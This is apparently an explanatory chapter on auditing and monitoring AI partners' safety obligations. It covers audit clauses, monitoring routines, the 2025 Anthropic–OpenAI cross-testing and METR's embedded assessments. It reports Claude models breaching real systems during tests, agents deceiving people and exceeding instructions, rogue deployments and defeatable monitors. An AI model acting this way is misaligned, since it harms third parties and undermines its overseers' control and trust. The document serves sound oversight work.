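# Monitoring and auditing partner organisations' compliance with AI safety obligations

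## Safety obligations between organisations and the basic terms of auditing

Few organisations build an advanced AI system alone. The company that trains a model may rent its computers from one firm, get training data from a university and hire a specialist to test whether the model can do anything dangerous. Each owes the others some duty of safety or ethics, but can't see whether the others are keeping their promises. Monitoring and auditing are the two ordinary ways to check. Both are much older than AI. Buyers, regulators and accountants use them to check factories, food and company accounts, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work. A partner organisation is any organisation that owes another a safety duty in AI work, whether as co-developer, supplier, contractor, deployer or fellow signatory of an agreement.

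In July 2026 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, discovered that three of its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity exercises run by an outside firm, Irregular. In these exercises, a model tries to break into simulated machines and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online, and neither company knew, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). The earliest intrusion dated back to April, as Hamit (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, so the assumption that the models were offline had been false, at least some of the time, for about three months. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding"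 with its partner, as quoted in SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*. This could have happened without anyone lying, because Anthropic relied on an assumption about another company's machines without finding out whether it was true.

### Where the obligations come from

Here, an obligation is a safety or ethics duty that an organisation has taken on or that a government has imposed on it. Obligations come from four sources.

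The most direct source of safety obligations between organisations is a contract. Irregular's testing for Anthropic presumably rests on one. The 48-author paper *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular audits of the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models. It reports that developers who let outside assessors see non-public information usually do so on individually negotiated terms that the public rarely sees.

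A company can also bind itself by a public commitment. Hamit reports that after the July incident Anthropic promised more rigorous checks on infrastructure that its outside testing partners run. That promise is not part of a contract with another party. In a joint agreement, several organisations make the same promise. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes one such agreement, a White House accord that six US technology companies signed in September 2026 and that includes independent audits.

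A developer must follow the law even if it has made no promises about safety. Brundage and colleagues name California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the initiatives that deal with largely the same risks as the audits they propose. Those audits would examine deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

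The source of a safety obligation affects who can demand an audit. Regulators, contracting parties and customers may ask for an external audit, according to *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the general manual for auditors from ISO, the international standards body. When a company has made a promise to the public at large, it is not obvious who can demand an audit.

### An invented project with four partners

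Suppose, for example, that four organisations build a model to assist doctors. A lead developer trains the model on a cloud provider's computers. A testing contractor checks whether the model could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network. A university laboratory supplies transcripts of conversations between doctors and patients as training data.

| Partner | Obligation | Source |
|---|---|---|
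| Lead developer | Test the model for dangerous capabilities before release | Its own public commitment, repeated in a joint agreement with rival developers |
| Cloud provider | Let no unauthorised person copy the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make the model what it is) | Contract with the developer |
| Testing contractor | Keep its tests cut off from the internet | Contract with the developer |
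| University laboratory | Hand over only transcripts whose speakers agreed to this use | Data protection law, and contract with the developer |

Each partner sees little beyond its own part. The contractor cannot tell whether doctors will use the version it tested. The developer has never seen the patients' consent forms, and it may not know if the contractor hires freelancers to write test problems. Contracts often address this last difficulty with a flow-down clause, which requires a partner to impose the same duties on its own subcontractors.

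### How an audit runs

An audit is a systematic examination of evidence against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. ISO adds that the process should be independent and documented. Its guidelines are for management systems in general, not AI specifically, but the order of work they describe works well enough for AI safety obligations, such as a contractor's duty to keep its tests off the internet.

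The auditor starts from the obligation and sets a criterion, which is a testable statement for judging whether the obligation has been met. Here the criterion might be that no machine in the test environment can open a connection to any address outside it. A criterion can come from a contract, a law, an industry standard or the organisation's own policy. The auditor also has to establish early whether the audit is feasible, since there is little to examine if a contractor refuses to show its network settings.

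Audit evidence is records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the criterion and that somebody can verify. The contractor's assurance that the machines are offline is a statement of fact, but it is weak evidence by itself. The auditor can compare it with the configuration files and connection logs, or try to reach an outside address from a test machine. An evaluation, meaning a test that measures some property of a model or system, can also supply evidence, but it is not an audit until somebody compares the result with a criterion.

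That comparison produces a finding that the machines either conform to the criterion or do not. If the criterion is a legal requirement, auditors use the terms compliance and non-compliance instead. A large audit produces many findings, and the auditor weighs them together to reach a conclusion.

The report then goes to whoever commissioned the audit, and sometimes to the public. Many arrangements give the audited organisation a redaction right, which lets it have specified information removed from the published report. Brundage and colleagues would give the company's board the full text and the public a shortened or redacted version. They would also give the company a formal chance to correct factual errors, but not to influence the conclusions. Finally, the contractor corrects the problem by closing the open connection, and the auditor returns to check that it did.

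### Turning a vague duty into a criterion

Unlike the contractor's obligation, the developer's is not yet close to being a criterion. "Test models before release" leaves open which models must be tested, since a developer keeps many versions at once, including snapshots from different points in training, previews for partners and variants for individual customers. It also leaves open what counts as a test, whether use by the developer's own staff counts as release, and what should happen if the results are bad. A developer that asked the model three questions the evening before launch could claim to have met the obligation. The White House accord is at a similar stage, since it sets no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

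One way to find out what a criterion must contain is to ask what an outsider would need in order to repeat the test. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report on practices among the AI developers who belong to that industry body, answers the question in some detail. The outsider needs a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules. Small matters count. Slightly different wording can change a model's score, and so can the temperature, a setting that governs how random its answers are. The Forum concedes that all this is often hard to obtain. For the invented project, a criterion on these lines might read:

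> Before anyone outside the developer's staff can use a version of the model, the contractor runs the agreed dangerous-capability tests on that version, once with safeguards on and once with them off. The developer files the prompts, settings, scoring rules and danger threshold before the first run, and keeps the complete logs for two years. If any score reaches the threshold, the developer delays the release until the board's safety committee makes a written decision.

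An auditor can check this line by line. The dates on the documents will help establish whether the developer filed the threshold before the first run. It is harder to establish whether the contractor tested the version that doctors now use. Brundage and colleagues suggest statistical signatures, which are patterns in a model's behaviour that an auditor can use to match the audited model to the deployed one.

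A testable criterion can still be a bad one. IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (2025), a guide from the staff of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, asks that criteria produce information that is relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The list was written for sustainability reports, but it can also be used to check the draft above. Fixing the threshold in advance helps with neutrality, because the developer can't choose a convenient number after seeing the scores. The draft is incomplete by the standard of Brundage and colleagues, who want audits to cover models that a company uses only internally, because it would let the developer's own staff use an untested model indefinitely. Relevance depends on the tests themselves. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a biological weapons test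 built on questions about pathogens, which may measure the ability to help make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. If it measures only general knowledge, the developer can meet the criterion while the public learns little about the danger.

### Monitoring between audits

An audit describes a period that has already ended. Monitoring is the continuing collection of reports, logs and incident notices between audits. AI systems need more monitoring than most things auditors examine because developers change them so often. A new tool, a looser filter or different standing instructions can alter what a system does even if the underlying model stays the same. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They propose that auditors examine slow-changing matters such as governance and safety culture in depth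 at intervals, hold an extra review after a major release or a serious incident, and leave fast-changing settings to automated monitoring. Each conclusion would also have a validity period, after which nobody should rely on it without reassessing it.

Monitoring uncovered the fault in the Irregular tests. OpenAI disclosed a similar incident on 21 July, and Anthropic began to search its own records. The search covered 141,006 test runs. According to Hamit, Anthropic halted its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July after finding suspicious transcripts, had identified all three intrusions by the next day, and told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Records of the April run must have existed for months before anyone checked them for intrusions, so monitoring evidently requires reviewing logs as well as collecting them.

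### First, second and third parties

Auditors classify audits by the examiner's relationship to the organisation being examined. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself or pays somebody to do it on its behalf. In a second-party audit, the examiner has an interest in the result, usually as a customer. In a third-party audit, the examiner is an independent body, and ISO includes certification firms and government agencies in this category.

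An audit is first-party if the cloud provider's own security team checks who can copy the weights, and second-party if the developer sends its engineers to check. It is still second-party if the developer sends a consulting firm, because the consultants act for the developer, which is the provider's customer. Anthropic's search of its own test records was first-party, and the checks it has promised on its partners' infrastructure would be second-party.

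AI companies use "third party" more loosely, often to mean anyone outside the company, and the difference causes confusion. The Frontier Model Forum counts as third-party assessment some work in which outsiders only supply the developer with expertise or extra staff during a busy period of testing. This work may be useful, but the people doing it are not judging whether the developer met an obligation. Press reports likewise call Irregular a third-party evaluation partner, although it was helping Anthropic test a model, not auditing the company.

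### How much confidence, and how much access

An audit's assurance level is how much confidence its conclusion deserves, given the auditor's access, time and methods. Two audits of the same cloud provider against the same criterion can therefore deserve very different amounts of trust. Accountants use two levels. Reasonable assurance, the level of an ordinary financial audit, is high but not absolute, and the auditor states a positive opinion. Limited assurance is based on less extensive work and is substantially lower. The auditor states only whether anything came to light that suggests a failure, as the IAASB explains.

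For the cloud provider, a limited-assurance conclusion might read, "We read the access rules and interviewed two administrators, and nothing came to our attention to suggest that unauthorised people could copy the weights." A reasonable-assurance conclusion might read, "In our opinion, the provider restricted access to the weights, in all material respects, as the contract requires." A hurried reader may miss that the first conclusion is compatible with a serious security gap somewhere the auditor did not look. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a finer scale for AI developers, with four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), on which reasonable assurance corresponds to AAL-2.

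An auditor's confidence depends largely on access, and access to the model itself comes in three degrees. With black-box access, the auditor can query the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as samples of internal logs, the model's written intermediate reasoning, or the raw scores from which it picks each next word. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, architecture and training data. The written reasoning can matter a good deal. SC Media reports that in the most serious of the July intrusions, Claude's reasoning indicated that it had recognised the systems as real and carried on. Its actions alone would not have shown whether it had recognised this. The borders between the degrees are not entirely firm. Brundage and colleagues list intermediate reasoning under grey-box access in their glossary but alongside black-box access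 in their description of the lowest assurance level.

All three terms apply only to models. Even with full white-box access, an auditor could not tell whether the patients in the university's transcripts consented. To check this, the auditor needs the consent forms and probably a conversation with the people who collected them.

### Five designs and three disputes

There are five main designs among proposals for checking on partners. Partners can monitor and audit one another under contract. A developer can host embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside the company with access to its internal systems and staff. Accredited auditors can apply common standards across the industry. A legislature can make audits compulsory. The fifth design relies on technical proof, with a partner's hardware producing an attestation (a formal statement, by a person or a machine, that something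 is true) that cryptography protects against forgery.

The advocates of these designs disagree on how much audit evidence can establish about an AI system and the company behind it, whether auditors report bad news about the companies that choose and pay them, and whether anyone can audit a project whose work is spread across many organisations.

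## The case for partners monitoring and auditing each other under contract

The most direct way for an organisation to check on a partner is to include the right to do so in their contract. They can do this without waiting for a new law or accreditation body, and the organisation doing the checking usually has good reasons to do it properly.

One reason for a developer to monitor its partners is that it bears much of the risk. If the testing contractor in the four-partner project leaves its machines online and the developer's model breaks into somebody's network, the developer's name appears in the news, as Anthropic's did in July 2026. The law can add another reason. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers the computer systems of banks, insurers and other financial firms. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, each firm remains fully responsible for its legal duties even when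 a supplier does the computing, so a bank can't satisfy its regulator by blaming its cloud provider.

A partner also understands the work it is auditing. The developer's engineers know which network settings matter to the contractor's tests, and they might notice that an hour is missing from a log. The Frontier Model Forum says that a developer's own staff know their systems deeply, while outside assessors use independent methods. A customer's engineers have some of both advantages, because they understand the technology but did not set up the machines they are checking.

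A partner can also act on what it finds. An academic who discovers that a testing company is careless can publish a paper about it, but a customer can stop sending the company work. DORA requires financial firms to secure the right to end a supplier's contract on several grounds, including evidence of weaknesses in how the supplier manages computer risk. The firm therefore doesn't have to wait until a weakness has caused harm.

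### The audit clause, term by term

How much a partner can find out depends on the wording of the contract. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a template for public bodies that buy AI systems which could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The template is a working document, not an official position of the Commission. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* page also offers a commentary and a lighter version for less risky systems. DORA, which is binding, lists what financial firms must put in their contracts with suppliers of computing services. Neither text was written for companies that build AI together, but most of the terms carry over.

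The model clauses let the buyer audit whether the supplier meets all its obligations under them, including those on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. The supplier must also keep technical documentation that is good enough for the buyer or a third party to assess compliance, so much of the evidence should exist before an audit begins. Under DORA, the customer should decide in advance, according to risk, which areas to audit and how often.

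A contract for AI testing should probably name what will be audited, such as network settings and connection logs, but allow the test methods to change. Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single questions and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations (reported by Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). If a contract lists only last year's tests, the auditor may be limited to them.

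The model clauses allow one audit per calendar year, or an audit in relation to any substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change after delivery that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Annual audits are infrequent for an AI system, because a fault that lasted as long as the one behind the July intrusions could begin and end between two of them.

The audit clause also lacks a notice period, so the parties have to agree on one. Long notice gives a supplier time to fix or hide problems before the audit, while no notice disrupts its work. For the testing contractor, ten working days might be enough before a routine audit and one day after an incident. The length matters less if the auditor can read logs from before the notice went out and the contractor cannot edit them.

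Under the model clauses, the supplier must provide all the information the buyer requires, make staff available for interviews and open its premises. It must keep the system's automatic logs for the whole term of the contract, and an optional clause lets the buyer read them in real time. DORA goes further for services that support a critical or important function. The customer has "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", and no other contract may limit their effective use. Neither text has a term for access to a model's weights or written reasoning. A developer that wants grey-box or white-box access to a partner's model should ask for it explicitly, because the parties could later disagree about whether "all information" covers it.

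Unrestricted access conflicts with the supplier's duties to its other customers. DORA lets the parties agree on alternative assurance levels if other clients' rights are affected, but that may not always resolve the conflict. In November 2024 somebody asked EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, how a Finnish telecoms operator could grant unrestricted access when Finnish law restricts who may see communications data. *DORA 134* records that EIOPA rejected the question because its question service does not deal with doubts about whether the law is correct.

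Confidentiality terms also determine who learns the result. The model clauses entitle the buyer to publish the audit's conclusions and give the supplier no right to redact them. A public body can perhaps insist on this, but private partners will usually want to keep the report between themselves. That is reasonable for most findings, but a confidentiality clause needs an exception for serious hazards to others. Without one, a developer could discover that an intruder can reach the weights of every model on the cloud provider's machines and be forbidden to warn the provider's other customers.

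The buyer pays for any auditor it hires. It also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for the supplier's own costs, unless the audit shows that the supplier failed to meet its obligations. A dispute over the fee doesn't entitle the supplier to suspend work. These terms are sensible, though they give the buyer a small financial interest in finding a failure.

The model audit clause covers only the supplier's own staff and locations, so it leaves out subcontractors. DORA requires the contract to state whether the supplier may subcontract a critical function, and on what conditions. Before signing, the customer must assess whether a long chain of subcontractors would weaken its ability to monitor the work. In the testing contractor's case, a flow-down clause could give the developer the same right to inspect a freelancer's test machines as it has to inspect the contractor's.

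After the audit, the buyer writes a report and sets a reasonable deadline for the supplier to correct any defects. A supplier that misses the deadline is automatically in default. But the duty to correct defects is carelessly drafted. Read literally, it applies only to breaches of "the obligations under this article", which is the article on audits, so it would cover a supplier's refusal to give the auditor access but not a dangerous fault the auditor found in the system. A separate article requires the supplier to correct any non-conforming system immediately, which presumably fills the gap, although a buyer would do better to amend the wording. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, complains that the official commentary gives buyers little help in putting the clauses into practice.

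A customer's last resort is to end the contract. DORA obliges financial firms to prepare for this with a tested exit plan for critical services and a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing them. Exit planning belongs in an audit scheme because a supplier has less reason to fear a bad report if it knows the customer cannot switch to another supplier.

### Pooled audits and second-hand reports

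A cloud provider with a thousand customers can't host a thousand separate inspections. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024), which sets detailed rules under DORA, therefore allows several customers of the same supplier to organise one pooled audit, using their own staff or a third party. Several AI developers that rent machines from one cloud provider could similarly agree on criteria for the security of model weights, hire one team, and share the cost and the report.

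In a pooled audit, the supplier undergoes one inspection instead of many, and a small customer gets expertise it could not afford alone. DORA requires firms to verify that their auditors have the right skills when a service is technically complex, and a pool makes this easier. The disadvantage is that every customer relies on the same team. If the team misses an open connection, no other customer's audit can catch it, and the shared list may omit a risk that only one customer faces.

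Customers can also use a certificate or audit report from the supplier, which is cheaper still. According to Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*, a financial firm may not rely solely on such documents over time. To use them, it must check that they cover the systems it considers key, that they are not obsolete, and that somebody tested whether the supplier's controls work in operation. It must also keep the contractual right to ask for a different scope and to carry out its own audits.

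These conditions would suit AI well. Suppose the cloud provider shows the developer a security certificate from last spring. The certificate may cover the provider's offices and customer database but not the machines that hold the weights, or it may rest on a written policy that nobody checked against actual logins. The developer would have to check for both problems before accepting the certificate.

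### The monitoring routine

Audits are periodic, so the contract also has to specify what each partner reports between them. DORA requires reporting obligations and notice periods for critical services, but its article on contract terms lets the parties set the number of hours or days. It also obliges the supplier to help after an incident, either free of charge or at a price agreed beforehand. This is useful because the parties then don't have to negotiate a fee while a model is running out of control on a network.

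For the four-partner project, the routine might look like this. All the deadlines are illustrative, and each runs from the moment of discovery.

| Partner | Regular report | Incident notice | Automated feed | What triggers a fresh audit | When the last finding expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead developer | Each quarter: model versions in use, with test results | 24 hours, if anyone uses an untested version | A record of every version put into use | A more capable model, new tools or a serious incident | When a new version replaces the audited one, or after six months |
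| Cloud provider | Each quarter: everyone who can reach the weights, and why | 24 hours, for any suspected copying | The access log for the weights | A move to another data centre, or an unexplained login | When the access rules change, or after a year |
| Testing contractor | Each month: test environments in use and who runs them | 4 hours, for any contact with an outside system | Hourly attempts to reach an outside address, plus the connection log | A new test environment or a new subcontractor | When the network settings change, or after three months |
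| University laboratory | With each delivery: number of transcripts and of matching consent forms | 72 hours, if a patient withdraws consent or complains | An automatic match between transcripts and consent records | A new clinic, or a new consent form | When the developer wants the data for a new purpose |

The last column applies a proposal by Brundage and colleagues, who want every finding to state the assumptions behind it and to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. The finding that the contractor's machines are offline depends on the network settings that the auditor examined. If somebody changes those settings, the finding lapses, even if the new settings turn out to be safe, and the developer has no valid finding until somebody checks the machines again. Without such a rule, people tend to keep citing an old audit until something goes wrong.

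Comparing the settings with a saved copy may not be enough, because a fault could arise in equipment outside the contractor's control. The hourly test checks directly whether an outside address can be reached, and if it can, an alarm goes to both companies. A test like this takes few resources to run and would probably have exposed the fault behind the July intrusions long before July.

A notification deadline that runs from discovery does not make anyone discover the problem sooner. By Hamit's account, Anthropic told Irregular and the affected organisations in July, about three days after it had identified the intrusions. A 24-hour deadline would have brought that notice forward by about two days, but it would not have shortened the months before Anthropic identified the intrusions.

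Most contracts provide for the supplier to tell the customer about faults, but in the July case the customer found the fault and had to tell the supplier. The European Commission's template covers a little of this by requiring a buyer to give the supplier, on request, any non-confidential information that the supplier reasonably needs to manage risk. Partners in AI work need a stronger duty to notify each other without waiting for a request.

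The lead developer's row is the weakest in the table. The university can perhaps check how the developer uses its transcripts, but no partner in the project has a contract that lets it audit whether the developer tests its models before release. That obligation rests on a public commitment and an agreement with rival developers. Audit rights normally belong to the customer, and in this project the developer is the customer of every other partner. Its rivals, as parties to that agreement, probably have the best claim to audit it.

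### When two rivals tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. The models were already public, and the testers reached them through an API, as outside programmers do. Each company relaxed some of the external filters that would have blocked the tests.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, which tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. In the most laborious part, a version of Claude acted as an automated auditor and played the user in thousands of invented situations. Claude also scored the transcripts, and it could rarely see which model had produced them. Each score was an average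 over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

No model from either company turned out to be severely misaligned, meaning disposed to act seriously against its developers' intentions. Overall, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, especially on misuse. When the standing instructions encouraged it, they gave detailed answers to simulated users who wanted help with bombs, drugs or terrorist attacks, and a plain request was usually enough. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

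OpenAI (2025) tested the two Claude models in four areas. Both were very good at putting their developer's instructions ahead of a user's, and matched o3's perfect score on a test of keeping a password secret. They were weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. On questions chosen to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more mistakes. In tests for scheming, roughly the covert pursuit of a model's own ends, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best.

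Both companies rightly warned against exact comparisons. Anthropic used software built for Claude that fed tool instructions to the OpenAI models as plain text, which almost certainly explains why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all transcripts. In a separate test of hidden sabotage, the Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their own software, which did not preserve the models' hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. OpenAI's tests of Claude had a similar problem. Some of the conversations it replayed to Claude came from people who had searched for weaknesses in particular models, and Claude's weaknesses may be different.

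Access was also unequal. OpenAI quotes long passages of Claude's written reasoning, but Anthropic couldn't run any test that required the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. A partner that wants equal access has to negotiate it for each kind of information, because access to the same interface may not provide it.

Nobody compared the results with an agreed criterion, so the exercise was not an audit in the sense used here. The Frontier Model Forum would probably class it as a robustness assessment, in which outsiders apply their own methods to see whether a developer's safety conclusions still hold. It was useful for that purpose. OpenAI regarded Anthropic's results as outside confirmation of much that it had found internally, and welcomed some unusual scenarios that it had not prioritised. But the exercise could not show whether either company tested its models before release, protected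 their weights or controlled what its staff did with unreleased models. The results also did not oblige either company to fix anything. Based on their own tests, OpenAI reported improvements in GPT-5 and Anthropic reported improvements in Claude Opus 4.1.

Anthropic expected such exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing because they take a lot of organising and the testers often don't know the other company's models well. It preferred to publish its tests so that anyone could run them.

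In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly discussing a more formal arrangement. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, describes a legally binding agreement under which each company would test the other's commercial models through an API and keep none of the other's data. No one had presented the agreement as complete, and the original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, describes the near-agreement in the past tense.

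A binding agreement would improve on the 2025 exercise, because neither company could quietly drop out after a bad result. However, the reported terms do not include a duty to correct faults, and depending on what counts as data, the data rule might require testers to delete the transcripts that prove a finding. It would be better to let a neutral party keep the transcripts under seal. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* contrasts the plan with both companies' pledges to give independent evaluators employee-like access, which would be much broader than API access.

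### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that a partner may not want to find anything wrong. If a developer discovers that its testing contractor has been careless for months, it may have to delay a launch, repeat the tests and explain publicly why it relied on the contractor. A developer two weeks from release therefore has a strong incentive to postpone the audit until the following month. Rivals that audit each other might trade lenient reports, or write harsh ones to win customers.

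The 2025 exercise is mildly reassuring on this point. Anthropic published results in which OpenAI's o3 did better than its own models, and OpenAI published results in which Claude did better than o3. However, the companies exchanged findings before publication to avoid misunderstandings, and outsiders cannot tell whether anything changed as a result. Little was at stake because the models had been on sale for some time and no release depended on the outcome. The exercise is therefore weak evidence of how a company would behave if a bad report threatened its own launch.

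Contracts can reduce the conflict of interest. The developer can assign the audit to people outside the product team who report to the developer's board, and the model clauses let a buyer hand all or part of the work to an independent auditor. In a pooled audit, other customers also read the findings, so one customer can't easily suppress them to protect its own launch. These measures don't remove the conflict, and hiring outsiders may only shift it to them. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the independence of third-party evaluators too.

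Trade secrets are easier to manage. The Frontier Model Forum warns that it may be impossible to repeat a developer's tests exactly if doing so would reveal the company's techniques. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers on strict terms. An AI company could let a few members of the audit team read certain documents on its premises under a tight confidentiality agreement, or use an AI system to summarise material too sensitive to share.

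Rivals auditing each other would need separated review teams. Team members would read the other company's material, pass on only their conclusions, and stay away from competing products for an agreed period. Staffing such a team is difficult because the people who can judge a frontier model are often those a developer most wants building its next one. Reviewers will also remember any clever training method they read about. A separated team seems adequate for checking security logs and test records, but few developers would open their training code to a competitor on these terms.

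Competition law matters most when the partners are rivals. It restricts what competitors may tell each other about prices, output and plans, and a joint decision to stop using a supplier could look like a boycott. This is already a practical question, since OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). An audit agreement can reduce the legal risk if the team reports only safety findings, leaves out launch dates and lets each company decide alone what to do about the supplier. DORA expressly allows pooled audits by financial firms, many of which compete with one another, which helps to show that competition law isn't an absolute obstacle. The reported pact between OpenAI and Anthropic would avoid most of these legal problems by covering only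 models already on sale, but testers would then not see unreleased models, which probably matter most.

Bargaining power limits what a partner can achieve by contract. If a university laboratory asks a large cloud provider for an on-site inspection, the provider will probably decline and send a certificate instead. Even specialist assessors have this problem. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Pooling requests helps, because a supplier can ignore one small customer more easily than forty.

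The law can also give every customer the same minimum terms. Under the rules that supplement DORA, a financial firm must assess before signing whether the supplier consents to terms that make audits possible in practice, including on site. The supplier therefore gets the same request from every bank in the EU, when it most wants the business. A public overseer also supervises the suppliers the financial sector depends on most. If a supplier blocks information requests or inspections, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months.

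The four-partner project has no such backing. If the cloud provider refuses an inspection, the developer can accept the provider's certificate or move its model to another provider. Moving could take months, and the new provider might offer the same terms.

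## The case for independent researchers working inside the developer

Contracts between partners leave the lead developer largely unexamined. The other three organisations in the project cannot find out whether it tested the model that doctors use, or what its engineers noticed during training and chose to ignore. An assessor working in the developer's office might be able to find out both.

The argument for this design starts from the limits of testing a finished product. Outside evaluators have often seen only a model's final checkpoint, the saved copy about to go on sale. Apollo Research, a laboratory that studies deception in AI, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A developer's own staff use a model long before the public does, so a model that behaves badly could do harm inside the company, for example by tampering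 with the training of its successor. Many dangers also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Even a perfect test of the model wouldn't reveal that the company's monitoring software skips some of the machines running it. Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo adds that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem that led OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) to attack the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

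In October 2026, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) proposed that outside researchers have roughly the access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, that an employee studying the same questions would have. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the proposal.

OpenAI's reasoning has moved in the same direction. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence for them, and to guard against blind spots. A year later, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the company was offering assessors source code and training data so that they could find failures it had not anticipated. Looking for unanticipated failures requires broader access than confirming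 a claim, because assessors can't know beforehand which documents to request.

Anthropic's main argument is that independent researchers let it be accountable without publishing everything it knows. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that some of this information would help criminals and some, such as details of training and computing power, is a trade secret, so an assessor reads the evidence and gives the public a conclusion. Anthropic compares this to banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer. The company admits that the comparison is imperfect, and one obvious difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners.

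### From informal pilots to the Frontier Risk Report

METR grew out of evaluation work at another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and its first work with developers was modest. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes pilots of "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures" with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, which supplied some non-public access and computing credits. METR wanted formal arrangements with guaranteed access but did not yet have them. The statement also says that ARC's work on OpenAI's GPT-4 was incomplete, because ARC still needed to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning (extra training) before anyone could reliably judge the model's dangerous capabilities. Without this clarification, readers could easily have assumed that METR had approved any model it had tested.

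METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out a more ambitious plan to periodically assess each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and then publish an assessment of the industry. The assessments would cover loss of control, the danger that AI systems act against their developers' wishes and the developers can't stop them.

For the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to selected non-public information, such as how their staff used those models. METR combined this with published evidence, six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure.

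The main question was whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish or appear to have finished. Outside artificial tests, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and it could be defeated.

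METR says its broad access let it state an upper limit on the risk without the caveats earlier projects had needed. That limit may not have held for long, since METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The companies kept some control over what the public learned. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve the disclosure of non-public evidence, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, describes the public version as an industry-wide summary of findings across the four companies. A hospital deciding whether to rely on one developer would presumably learn more from the private report on that developer.

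METR soon tried closer access under stricter terms. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, but they had to be accompanied on site and leave their work devices in the building. They found several new vulnerabilities. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so, so readers can't tell whether the summary is complete.

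### The arrangements of autumn 2026

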